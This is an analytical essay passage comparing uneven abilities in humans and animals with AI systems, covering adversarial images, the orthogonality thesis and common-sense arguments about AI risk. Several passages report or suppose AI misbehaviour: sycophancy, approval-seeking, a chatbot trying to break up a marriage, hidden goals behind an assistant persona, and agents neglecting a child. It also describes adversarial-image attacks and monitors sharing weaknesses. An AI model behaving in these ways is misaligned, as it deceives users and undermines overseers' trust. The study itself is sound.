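A person without any general disability can also have a severe deficit in one ability. People with face blindness, or prosopagnosia, can see a face clearly but not tell whose it is. Some lose the ability to recognise faces through brain damage, while others never had it. The neurologist and author Oliver Sacks was face-blind all his life. He said he had several times apologised for nearly bumping into a large bearded man, then realised he was looking in a mirror.

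This might only mean that faces are harder to recognise than other things. All faces have the same parts in much the same arrangement, so a slight general weakness in recognition might show up with faces first. To rule this out, researchers look for someone with the opposite problem. In 1997 Morris Moscovitch and colleagues described a man, C.K., who recognised faces normally after a head injury but had great trouble with everyday objects. In a painting of a face made of fruit and vegetables, he could see the face but not identify the fruit.

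Neuropsychologists call such a pair of cases a double dissociation. Each person can do a task that the other cannot. If success at both tasks depended on a single resource, and having more of it never made anyone worse, the person with less would do no better than the other on either task. But a face-blind person does worse than C.K. with faces and better than him with objects, so the two must differ in at least two respects.

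That is a strong argument against explaining all recognition by one quantity, but a weaker one for a brain made of separate modules. C.K. did badly with upside-down faces, which suggests that other people recognise those partly with the processes he had lost. Recognising faces and recognising objects therefore seem to involve some of the same processes. David Plaut showed in 1995 that a double dissociation can occur without a separate component for each task. He damaged an artificial neural network that had learned to read words. Damage in one place made it worse at abstract words than concrete ones, and damage in another had the opposite effect, although the whole network normally helped to read both kinds.

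These patients are also rare, which is why researchers write about them. Their cases show which abilities can be impaired separately, but not how often this happens. A population in which a few people have such deficits can still show a strong general factor.

The same reasoning applies to AI models. In the ARC Prize results, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did worse than Inkling 2 Small on both sets of static puzzles but better on the interactive games. If these small differences are not due to chance, no single quantity can explain how the two models compare. Even then, the differences would not show that either model has a separate part for playing games.

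### A memory for digits that did not extend to letters

Training can also produce extremely narrow ability. In the late 1970s, the psychologists William Chase and K. Anders Ericsson studied one student, S.F., as he practised remembering digits. They read him random digits at one per second and asked him to repeat them in order. The next sequence was one digit longer if he was right and one digit shorter if he was wrong.

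S.F. began with an ordinary span of seven digits. Chase and Ericsson (1979), in *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span*, reported that his span rose to 38 after about six months and 70 after 18 months, with slightly over 200 hours of practice in total. It eventually reached about 80. Anyone who tested him only on digits would have concluded that he had one of the best memories in the world.

S.F. owed his results to a method that suited digits. He was a good long-distance runner and remembered groups of digits as running times. For example, he remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He treated many of the remaining groups as ages or dates, so 893 became 89.3, the age of a very old man, and 1946 became the year after the Second World War ended.

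This trick alone should have limited S.F. to 28 digits, if he could hold seven groups of at most four digits each. He went beyond this by arranging the groups in a hierarchy that he planned before each sequence began. The researchers taught his system to a second runner, who after about 75 hours was ahead of where S.F. had been at that stage. Another volunteer invented her own system, based on dates and times of day, but she made up her groups as she went and got stuck at about 18 digits.

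After S.F. had practiced with digits for three months, Chase and Ericsson gave him letters instead, and his span fell to about six consonants. They concluded that he had not enlarged his short-term memory. He still handled only three or four groups at a time and had learned to store the rest in long-term memory.

The letter test involved only one person and came long before S.F. reached 80 digits, but it is convincing because his method of treating digits as running times did not apply to letters. He could probably have learned to remember letters too, but he would have had to develop a separate system for them. His training resembled the reinforcement learning that developers use on language models, because each attempt received a definite score and he improved by using whatever strategy raised it. No one could tell from a high score alone whether he had improved his memory or his method.

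### Birds that remember where they buried seeds

Some animals have a similarly specialised memory that they did not get from practice alone. Clark's nutcracker, a bird of western North America, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds in autumn and lives on them for months. In laboratory experiments that Russell Balda and Alan Kamil published in 1992, nutcrackers buried seeds in a room and still found them at rates better than chance about nine months later.

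Nutcrackers live on buried seeds, so they need a good memory for places. In 1995, Deborah Olson and colleagues tested whether they are also better at remembering other things, by comparing them with three species of jay that depend less on stored food. Each bird saw a light in one position and, after a delay, had to peck at a different position. The nutcrackers did much better than the jays at this, but they had no such lead when the birds had to remember a colour instead of a position.

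### Ayumu and the practised students

Inoue and Matsuzawa reported in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007) that a young chimpanzee had beaten university students at a memory test. They had taught six chimpanzees, three mothers and their offspring, to touch the numerals 1 to 9 on a screen in order. In the memory test, five numerals appeared briefly before white squares covered them, and the chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. Guessing would succeed once in 120 attempts on average.

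Ayumu was the best of the young chimpanzees. He did about equally well whether the numerals stayed on the screen for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, although the shortest time is too brief to look around the screen. His mother Ai and nine students all got worse as the time became shorter, and Ayumu did significantly better than the students at 430 and 210 milliseconds. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have an extraordinary working memory for numerals, better than that of adult humans.

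The comparison was unequal, however, because Ayumu and Ai had ten sessions of 50 trials each, after years of similar tasks, while the students had one session. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009), two people who were given practice matched Ayumu's accuracy of about 79% at the shortest display time. Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two students with numerals that stayed on the screen for 650 milliseconds, and by the end the students were right 100% and 98% of the time. They then substantially outperformed Ayumu at 210 milliseconds too, although they had hardly practised at that speed.

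These replies remove the evidence that chimpanzees have a better memory than people. Ayumu's performance was still impressive, since he did as well as two of the four practised adults at a task with symbols that chimpanzees never meet in the wild. But his result, like S.F.'s, is a poor guide to how well he would remember other things. In a later study, 13 chimpanzees in a zoo searched containers for food and had to keep track of where they had already looked. Some could remember at least their last four choices. Christoph Voelter, one of the researchers, says in Seed Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory* that chimpanzees performed much like seven-year-old children in this task, which did not rely on extensive training.

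### Apes and small children

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half on the same 16 tasks. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as following a reward as it moved between hiding places or judging which of two amounts was larger. Six were social, such as copying a solution or working out what someone was trying to do. If the children simply had more general intelligence than the apes, they should have had a similar lead on both kinds of task.

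| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Tracking a reward as hiding places move | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
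| Pointing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Judging what someone meant to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The children were no better than the chimpanzees at physical tasks overall, but they were far better at social ones. Herrmann and colleagues argue that people evolved special skills for learning from each other, and that children use these skills to learn mathematics, tool use and everything else their culture has developed. An early advantage in this one area could therefore lead to the wide range of abilities that human adults have.

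A large part of the social gap comes from one task, copying a solution, which had only three problems but makes up a third of the total score. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees shrinks from about 38 percentage points to 20, which is still substantial. The apes also had to learn from and communicate with human experimenters. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies found no sign that apes did better on such tasks with their own species. They also found that bolder apes did no better on the social tasks, so shyness probably does not explain the result.

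The chimpanzees and children also differed greatly on individual physical tasks, despite having equal averages across them. The chimpanzees were much better at using the stick, and the children were much better at working out where a reward was from its noise. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the children's special strength may therefore be in understanding hidden causes, including other people's intentions, rather than in social life as such. Either way, a single scale of intelligence would summarize the differences between the species poorly.

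### Clever Hans

Observers can badly misjudge an animal's abilities, even after seeing it succeed many times. In the early 1900s, Wilhelm von Osten, a retired teacher in Berlin, exhibited a horse named Hans who answered questions by tapping his hoof. Hans appeared to add, work with fractions, tell the time and read. In 1904 a commission that included the psychologist Carl Stumpf found no trickery, and Hans could often answer even when von Osten was not there.

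Stumpf's student Oskar Pfungst then changed what the questioners knew. In one test, two people each whispered a number to Hans and asked him to add them. Neither heard the other's number, so nobody present knew the sum. Hans nearly always got it wrong, though he was nearly always right when a questioner knew the answer. He also did badly when blinkers prevented him from seeing the questioner.

Pfungst discovered that questioners bent forward slightly to watch the hoof and raised their heads a tiny bit when Hans reached the correct number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw this movement. The questioners did not know they were making it, and Pfungst found it hard to stop making it himself. He later took the horse's part, tapping while other people thought of a number, and could usually tell from their movements when to stop.

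Hans was extremely good at reading people but could not calculate. The mistake was to take correct answers produced by one ability as evidence of another. Testers could make the same mistake about the network that used rulers to identify malignant skin lesions. Repeating the original test would not have exposed the mistake in either case, because it would only have produced more correct answers. Pfungst's test worked because it removed a cue while leaving the arithmetic unchanged.

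### Morgan's canon

In 1894, a decade before the investigation of Hans, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan published a rule against overestimating animals. Under Morgan's canon, one should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. Morgan's dog Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him learn to do this. Tony first lifted the latch by accident while looking out through the railings at various places, and over some weeks he gradually stopped trying the wrong places. A visitor who had not seen him learn might have thought that he understood how latches work.

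Tony's case supports the canon less than it may seem to. Morgan rejected the more flattering explanation because he had seen how the dog learned, not because of a rule against flattering explanations. The canon also needs a way to decide which faculties are lower. Reading tiny head movements is not obviously simpler than adding two small numbers, since machines in Morgan's time could add but could not read a face.

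Someone who follows the canon and always prefers the lower explanation will rarely give an animal too much credit, but may often give it too little. Morgan later clarified that the canon allowed higher explanations if there was independent evidence that the animal had the faculty. With this addition, the canon is also good advice about language models. A correct answer is not enough to show that a model understands something if a familiar phrase could have produced it. But if changing a model's internal representation of an animal also changes its answer about how many legs the animal has, there is evidence beyond the answer itself, and it is no longer more cautious to insist that the model is only matching patterns.

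### The digger wasp

The best-known story of an animal with too little intelligence is about a wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to look, then comes out and drags it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to look again. In the popular version, she will do this forty times without pulling the cricket straight in. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless behaviour, and Daniel Dennett used the story repeatedly over 30 years.

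*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported in 1879 that one wasp had gone through the routine forty times. But Fabre also tested a second colony of the same species. After two or three repetitions, a wasp there seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in, and her neighbours eventually did the same. Fabre treated these wasps as exceptions, which suited his view that God had given insects fixed instincts.

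George and Elizabeth Peckham, two American entomologists, repeated the test around 1900 with another species. On the first day, the fifth time they moved her prey, their wasp pulled it straight in. She did so after four moves on the next day, and after seven rounds of the routine on the last. Morgan was among the first to pass on their finding, despite his reputation for giving animals little credit. The book from which the engineer Dean Wooldridge took the story in 1963 describes the Peckhams' wasp in the same passage as the forty repetitions, but Wooldridge left that part out, and philosophers and cognitive scientists copied his version.

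Later studies also had mixed results. The largest that Keijzer describes was part of a five-year study that Jane Brockmann published in 1985. She tested 31 wasps and moved each one's prey up to 15 times.

| What the wasp did | Number of wasps |
|---|---|
| Repeated the routine all 15 times | 12 |
| Pulled the prey in from a new position | 10 |
| Gave up looking for the prey | 5 |
| Did not finish for other reasons | 4 |

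The routine also has uses that the story leaves out. Walter Teschner pointed out in 1959 that some wasps enter the burrow to turn around, so they have to go in again each time the prey moves. Brockmann thought that going back prevents prey from getting stuck in the entrance. Digger wasps also do things that require a good memory. Gerard Baerends found that one species looks after several nests at once. After a single inspection, the wasp remembers how much food a nest needs and adjusts her deliveries for the rest of the day.

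Keijzer is right that the story misrepresents wasps in general, but 12 of Brockmann's 31 wasps did repeat themselves as often as she let them. The mistake was to use the most striking behaviour of some individuals in an artificial situation to describe the whole mind of the species. Keijzer suggests that the story was useful to two opposing camps, so neither had much reason to check it. It let people like Fabre contrast insects with the human soul, and let people like Dennett suggest that human minds are mechanisms too.

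Anecdotes about chatbots can lead to the same error. One model could pass or fail the question of whether to walk to a car wash depending on its instructions, much as Fabre's wasps differed between colonies. A fair description has to include both results, because the failure is more memorable and, taken alone, supports too simple a conclusion about what language models are.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

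Chilson and Schwitzgebel report that the philosopher Susan Schneider has called chatbots "savant systems" because they greatly exceed people at some things and fall far below them at others. The term describes their test scores well, but a savant has much more in common with other people than a chatbot does. Peek's brain had developed unusually, but it was a human brain, and he grew up with a body and a family. Someone meeting him could safely assume that he knew what hunger feels like and knew that a dropped cup falls.

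Animals are a better comparison in one respect, because their strengths reflect what their ancestors needed to survive, much as a language model's strengths reflect its training data and rewards. Someone who knows that nutcrackers live on buried seeds can guess that they remember places well, and someone who knows that a developer rewarded a model for working code can guess that it programs well.

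Weaknesses are harder to predict in this way. An animal that can't do something essential to its life leaves no descendants, so its worst gaps tend to lie outside the conditions in which it evolved. For example, a wasp rarely meets an experimenter who keeps moving her cricket. Training a language model imposes no such minimum level of ability. It improves the model's results across a huge number of examples, and good results on most of them can make up for terrible results on a few. A model can therefore be bad at something central to its job. The AI agents that overlooked a child waiting at school, for instance, failed at the kind of errand people wanted them for.

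Models also change much faster than species. A description of the nutcracker's memory will probably still be accurate in a century, but a list of what language models could not do in March 2026 would have included the games of ARC-AGI-3 and been wrong by September. Developers can add training data for a known weakness within months.

Human development is a poor guide to where a language model's gaps will be. Almost everyone who can prove theorems learned about cups, cars and other people first, so we can infer a person's everyday knowledge from their mathematical skill. We cannot safely make the same inference about a language model, because it does not have to learn in that order.

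Great ability in one area can exist alongside a deep and lasting gap in another. This is one conclusion from people and animals that does apply to AI, because it does not depend on how a mind acquired its abilities. Sacks's face blindness is enough to show that human intelligence can have such a gap, and nobody took it as proof that he was not intelligent. So a single foolish mistake does not prove that a language model lacks intelligence, even if no healthy adult would make it. But finding out which mistake a particular model will make next requires testing that model, because it cannot be predicted from the examples of Sacks, nutcrackers or wasps.

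## Whether great ability can coexist with severe incompetence

Sacks's face blindness does not show whether AI systems will keep having severe gaps in their abilities as they improve. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think they will, because these systems work so differently from people. The psychologist Steven Pinker and others have argued nearly the opposite, that a system intelligent enough to be dangerous would have too much common sense to make a disastrous mistake about what people want from it.

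### Savant systems and strange intelligence

*From LLMs to the Global Brain* (Schneider, 2024) argues that AI may skip human-level intelligence on the way from narrow systems to superintelligence, which exceeds people at virtually everything. People often expect AI to pass through these three stages in order. Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a system whose behaviour on cognitive tasks matches a normal person's. Chatbots are not strict AGI, but she considers them general intelligences in a looser sense, as dogs and octopuses are, because they combine information from different senses and subjects.

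Schneider calls chatbots savant systems because they can write a ten-page paper in seconds but also make up answers, tell users what they want to hear and repeat the biases in their training data. Some have behaved erratically, such as a Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a reporter's marriage in 2023. Schneider doubts that such systems will ever become strict AGI, since no developer would weaken a superhuman skill just to meet a definition. This is a good reason to expect AI to stay unlike humans, but it applies only to AI's strengths, and she allows that future systems may overcome the deficits.

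Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on her idea by contrasting familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it resembles ours, either in what it does or in how it does it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its answer was familiar but its method was strange. *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* (2023), a blog post in which Schwitzgebel credits the idea to Chilson, gives the example of AlphaGo's match against a Go champion in 2016. AlphaGo won four of the five games, helped by moves that experts thought bizarre, and in the game it lost it made mistakes typical of simple computer programs.

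Their argument has four premises and two conclusions:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence.
2. There are a great many goals and environments, and any way of weighting them is arbitrary.
3. AI systems differ from people in their architecture, training data and goals, so they use different methods.
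4. Different methods fail in different places.
5. Even very capable AI systems will therefore probably fail at some tasks that look obvious to people.
6. Such a failure does not by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.

The prediction that AI will fail at obvious tasks depends on how AI differs from people. It would be just as plausible if everyone agreed on how much weight to give each task when judging general intelligence. Those weights matter for the claim that such a failure doesn't disprove general intelligence. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

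### Pictures that fool machines

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example of strange intelligence is the adversarial image, a picture with small changes that make a machine misidentify it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a network had classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a particular wrong answer. If x is the list of pixel values in the picture, r is the change and f gives the network's label, the problem is to

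minimise the size of r, subject to f(x + r) = the chosen wrong label,

while keeping every pixel within its normal range. An exact solution is usually too hard to compute, so they used an approximate method. It worked on every picture they tried, and the changes were hard or impossible to see. In one set of photographs, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

Random changes to an image are much less likely to make a network misclassify it than changes chosen for that purpose. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still got 51% right. It got none right after much smaller changes designed to fool it.

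Simple arithmetic helps to explain the difference. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by either 1 or −1, adds the results and answers "dog" if the total is above zero. Someone who knows the multipliers can lower the total by 100 by changing every pixel by 0.01 in the right direction. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically moves by about 1. Real networks are more complicated, but they too combine many small signals.

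Different networks can share weak points. Pictures of digits that Szegedy and colleagues designed to fool one network also fooled a smaller one 20.3% of the time, although random noise of a greater average size caused the smaller network no errors. Some pictures even fooled networks trained on entirely different examples. If one AI system is used to check another's work, it may therefore miss the other's mistakes because it has the same weakness.

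In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that even very accurate classifiers of this kind are not learning "the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, they compared the classifiers to a Potemkin village because they are convincing only on ordinary pictures.

### Patterns that people can't see

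Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues gave a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They define a feature as anything a classifier can measure in a picture, such as how furry it looks. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it remains useful after someone makes small changes to the picture designed to mislead the classifier. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will learn from any faint pattern that helps it tell dogs from cats, even if people can't see it.

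To test this, they altered a picture of, say, a dog until a network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". To a person it still looked like a dog with the wrong label. They built a training set this way, trained a new network only on that set, and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. In one version they chose each wrong label at random, and in another they gave all pictures of one kind the same wrong label, such as "cat" for every dog. The table shows how often the new networks correctly classified ordinary pictures from two collections.

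| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same wrong label for each kind | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. CIFAR-10 has ten kinds of picture, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. A network that had learned only what people can see in its training pictures would have done worse than that, because it would have called every ordinary dog a cat. The network must have learned from the patterns that people can't see, and those patterns must also be present in ordinary pictures.

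Chilson and Schwitzgebel infer that a network that misclassifies an adversarial image is "responding reasonably, but using an alien reasoning process". The experiment supports part of this claim by showing that many such errors have a consistent cause, namely patterns that also help networks classify ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accept that these patterns do not explain every error, because another researcher had constructed adversarial images that exploit no useful pattern.

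It is harder to say that the network's response is reasonable. A pattern can predict labels well in one collection of pictures and have nothing to do with the objects in them. Rulers beside malignant skin lesions are an example, and nobody thinks a classifier that relies on them has a nonhuman understanding of cancer. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes patterns that result from how a collection was assembled from small patterns that look meaningless alone but occur together with things people recognise. A network that relies on the first kind is faulty by any standard, since it will fail on pictures from elsewhere. If it relies on small patterns that occur with real fur, its method is unusual but not foolish.

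In either case, the altered picture still shows a dog, so a network meant to label pictures as people would has labelled it incorrectly, even if its unusual method explains the error.

### Optical illusions

People also make visual mistakes that look absurd to an outsider. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that nobody treats this as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. They argue that anyone who dismisses a classifier for mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle should explain why human mistakes don't count in the same way.

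The comparison with visual illusions is a good reply to someone who thinks that one ridiculous error disproves intelligence. It is less reassuring about competence, because people can discover their own illusions. Someone who suspects that the lines are equal can measure them, and will then trust the ruler even though the lines still look different. An AI system that could check its first impression this way would be much safer to rely on. The comparison is therefore fairest when a system has the means to check and some reason to use them.

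Schwitzgebel adds in a 2023 post that people have designed their surroundings to suit human eyes. Roads have lane markings and cars have headlights partly because human drivers would otherwise make many more mistakes. Some tasks look obvious because people have long worked to make them so, which puts machines at a disadvantage in comparisons with people. Schwitzgebel expects driverless cars to make fewer "stupid" errors if societies adapt their roads to them.

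### Arbitrary weights and rankings

Some rankings are meaningful even without a correct set of weights. If one system does at least as well as another on every ability, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4 on the Hendrycks test, the order is the same whatever the weights. Even when each side is ahead on some abilities, most plausible weights may give the same order. Suppose a person scores 60 on each of ten kinds of task, while an AI system scores 90 on nine of them and 40 on the tenth. The system has the higher total unless the tenth task counts for at least 60% of it.

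Chilson and Schwitzgebel could reply that the list of tasks is arbitrary too, since dividing the tenth task into a hundred smaller ones would make the person the winner. That is true of intelligence in the abstract, but someone choosing an assistant has particular work in mind, which settles which tasks belong on the list and roughly how much each matters. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that one can judge intelligence relative to a range of goals. They object only to treating one such judgment as a measurement of intelligence itself.

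A total score can also be the wrong measure. A pilot who is superb at everything except landing should not fly a plane, whatever her average. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention that one could design a score so that sufficient incompetence at an important task lowers the total despite success elsewhere, though they think any exact formula would be arbitrary. Someone hiring a pilot does not need such a formula. Incompetence at landing makes a candidate unfit for the job, but it leaves open how intelligent she is.

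They also defend AI by pointing out how narrow people are. Humans cannot survive at the bottom of the sea without equipment or sense electrical fields in water, but it would be unfair for a dolphin to blame us for this. They compare this to entering an autonomous car in a chess tournament and complaining about its play. The defence is sound for a car that plays chess badly, but it does not excuse a car that drives badly or an assistant that mishandles errands, because people built these systems to do those tasks.

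The weakest evidence that great ability can coexist with severe incompetence is Gardner's claim that human abilities are largely separate, since people's scores on different mental tests clearly correlate. The case for coexistence does not depend on his claim, however, because correlated abilities need not be equally strong.

### Whether different methods mean different mistakes

Schwitzgebel gives a reason to expect AI's mistakes to differ from ours. Every limited mind relies on simplified models and shortcuts because the world is too complicated to work out completely, and each shortcut fails somewhere. A system with very different shortcuts should fail in different places than we do. For example, he reports that GPT-4 seemed not to realise that a hot skillet would cool by the next day.

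A system built differently from us may still use the same shortcuts. Antikythera's *Generality* describes studies in which language models took psychological tests designed to expose hasty human reasoning. Models that answered without working through the problem step by step tended to use the same kinds of shortcut as people. This is not surprising, because the models learned from human writing, which is full of human mistakes.

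Very different systems might also end up representing the world in similar ways. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) describes the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical picture of reality, even when trained on different kinds of data. If the hypothesis is right, and the human brain has formed much the same picture, AI should become less strange internally as it improves. The evidence is mixed. Other researchers corrected the measurements for model size and found much weaker signs of overall convergence, although the models still tended to represent the same things as most similar to each other.

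Pierucci and colleagues also point out that convergence between models would not make them easier for people to understand, since two models could share a distinction for which humans have no concept. No one has shown that current models use such distinctions, but the paper proposes ways to look for them. One reason it gives to take the possibility seriously is that researchers usually search a network for concepts they already have, such as truth or refusal. Such searches are likely to make models look more familiar than they are.

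The difference between AI and people therefore makes some unfamiliar mistakes likely, but it is a poor guide to which ones and does not show how many there will be. A system that succeeded at 99.99% of 100,000 kinds of everyday task would still fail at ten kinds, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's prediction would be correct. The prediction would also be correct if the system failed at a third of them, but only then would the system be severely incompetent in any ordinary sense.

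### How long the gaps last

Developers have a strong incentive to fix gaps that annoy customers or cause harm. Schneider notes that Microsoft's chatbot behaved erratically less often after its release, which suggests that companies can reduce such behaviour through training on human feedback. The best language models also overcame most of their difficulty with the ARC-AGI-3 games in six months. The difference between AI and people can't by itself explain why some gaps disappear so fast.

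Adversarial images show that repair can also be slow, even when researchers have known about a problem for years. In a promising first step, reported in 2013, Szegedy and colleagues kept adding new adversarial images to a small network's training data, and its error rate on ordinary handwritten digits fell below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for the best alternative they mention. Yet *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) found that current models remain vulnerable. Its attack calculates changes to an image using only the part of the model that processes pictures.

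Progress has been slow partly because fixing the weakness can make a network less accurate. If faint patterns help a network classify ordinary pictures, a network that ignores them has less information to use. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that when Ilyas and colleagues removed such patterns from the training pictures, the networks became harder to fool but less accurate on natural images. A developer who wants the highest score on an ordinary test therefore has a reason not to fix the weakness.

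Another reason is that attackers search for failures deliberately. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial images as lying in "pockets" that random sampling would rarely find. An ordinary user might never come across one, while an attacker with a search program could find one for almost any picture. A rare failure may be a minor nuisance in a system that no one attacks, but it can be severe in one that guards a building or filters dangerous requests, because someone will look for it and use it repeatedly.

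Developers can most easily repair failures that are common and easy to recognise, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel have stronger grounds for predicting that unusual failures will keep appearing than for predicting that any particular one will last.

### The common-sense argument

Stories about dangerous AI often involve a brilliant system with a foolish idea of what people want. In an example by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips converts everything within reach into paperclips. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Steven Pinker argued that such a machine makes no sense, because it would be clever enough to outwit humanity yet would make an elementary mistake about what its instructions meant. Pinker regards working out what a speaker means and balancing conflicting goals as part of intelligence, rather than as separate features that engineers might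 leave out.

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore made a similar argument in a 2014 paper about a machine he called a "maverick nanny". The machine's goal is to make people happy, and it decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in pleasure. It would know that people were begging it to stop, and that fallible programmers had written its instructions. Loosemore argued that it could carry on only by treating its own conclusions as infallible. A system that dismissed evidence this way, he reasoned, would make similar errors in everything else it did, and would never become intelligent enough to be a threat.

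Mitchell's objection is more general. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, summarises a talk in which she called it a fallacy to suppose that intelligence can be described "purely", apart from a particular agent's goals and limitations. Human learning depends on motives such as curiosity, aims such as cooperation and habits such as watching where other people look. If intelligence always develops together with such motives, one can't simply imagine a human-like intellect and give it a goal about paperclips.

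These arguments rely partly on how abilities go together in people. A human engineer who could design a power station would also understand that nobody wants it to flood a town. If AI is a strange intelligence, we can't safely assume the same of an AI system, which might be superb at engineering but poor at recognising what people take for granted.

A system can also be dangerous without being brilliant at everything. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) uses "savant" for any software that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few areas, even a pocket calculator. He argues that the harm a system can do depends on the equipment or people it can direct. For example, software that is superhuman only at biology could help a malicious person design a deadly microbe. He also notes that snakes kill about a hundred thousand people a year despite their tiny brains.

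Pinker's argument is stronger against the scenario he had in mind. To deceive governments for years and resist every attempt to stop it, a system would need to predict what people believe and want. It is hard to see how it could do this without knowing that people object to being turned into paperclips. The argument therefore makes it less plausible that a skilled strategist would cause a catastrophe by misunderstanding its instructions, but it has little bearing on a system with narrower skills and too much access.

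### Knowing what people meant and not caring

Another reply grants that the system would understand its instructions perfectly. In a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, Rob Bensinger answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument. He argued that a system could know exactly what its programmers had meant and still pursue what they had actually built it to pursue. Humans are in a similar position. Natural selection favoured sexual desire because it led to offspring, but people who understand this still use contraception, because they can want sex without wanting children.

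Bostrom had stated the underlying principle in 2012 as the orthogonality thesis, which is that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He claimed only that such combinations are possible, which leaves open how likely developers are to produce a capable system with a terrible goal.

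Loosemore answers that a sensible machine would treat an instruction as evidence of what its programmers wanted and reconsider any interpretation that horrified them. This would be right for a machine whose goal was to do what they wanted, because the dopamine drip would be a mistake by its own standards. But if its goal was simply to raise dopamine levels, their horror would not be evidence of a mistake. Loosemore needs to show that an intelligent machine must have the first goal, and an argument about how well it handles evidence does not show that.

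Mitchell objects more directly, doubting that goals and intelligence can vary independently. Human intelligence developed together with curiosity and cooperation, which partly supports her, but other kinds of intelligence could develop with other motives. People also differ greatly in how much they care about others, and a skilled fraudster may understand his victims better than their friends do.

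The critics have a better argument now than they had in 2013 because of how developers train language models. Bensinger worried that programmers would have to specify a goal before the machine could understand what they meant by it. But a language model already has some grasp of what people want when developers start to train it as an assistant, so developers can use that understanding instead of writing out every human wish as a formula.

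But training still has to connect that knowledge to behaviour. Because human feedback rewards responses that people approve of, a model may learn to seek approval instead of to be helpful. Pierucci and colleagues cite earlier work on the possibility that a system acquires goals that match its training objective during training but lead it to behave differently in new situations.

They also describe two views of what lies behind a chatbot's behavior. In the first, a model learns to imitate many characters from human writing, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. The assistant's goals and beliefs would then be roughly human, and a character with common sense would probably also have ordinary concern for others. In the second, the underlying model has goals of its own and only plays the assistant. Bensinger's worry would then apply in full, because the model could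 understand people well enough to play a considerate character without sharing any of that character's concerns.

### Three kinds of failure

The two sides are often talking about different failures. Suppose a babysitter gives a biscuit containing nuts to a child who is allergic to them. She may not have known about the allergy, she may have known but not thought it worth reading the label, or she may have read the label and then picked up the wrong packet. The result for the child is the same in each case, but preventing a repeat would require different changes.

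| Failure | Evidence for it in an AI system | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing | The system cannot supply the relevant fact when someone asks | Better information or training |
| Knowing but not caring | It supplies the fact, but reliably acts against it even after a reminder | Changing what training rewards |
| Knowing and caring but acting badly | It supplies the fact and usually chooses the right action, but sometimes fails to carry it out | Better memory, repeated attempts or outside checks |

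People who see language models as a cultural technology may reject any talk of a model knowing or caring, since, as Mitchell observes, it would be strange to say that a library "knows" things. They can still use the table, because it describes patterns of behaviour. In this sense, a system "cares" about an outcome if it reliably acts to bring it about when it has the necessary information.

Pinker's common-sense argument concerns a system that lacks the right information, and Bensinger's reply concerns one that lacks the right goal. Neither addresses a system that has both but still does the job badly, although many everyday complaints about chatbots seem to describe this kind of failure.

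It can be hard to tell the three apart, as with the AI agents that overlooked a child waiting at school. They may not have known about the pickup, either because they never opened the message that mentioned it or because the harness dropped the message from their context. They may have had the information but ignored it, which the table calls not caring, because their training had rewarded them for finishing their assigned task and not for noticing other obligations. Or they may have planned the pickup and then lost track of it while dealing with something else.

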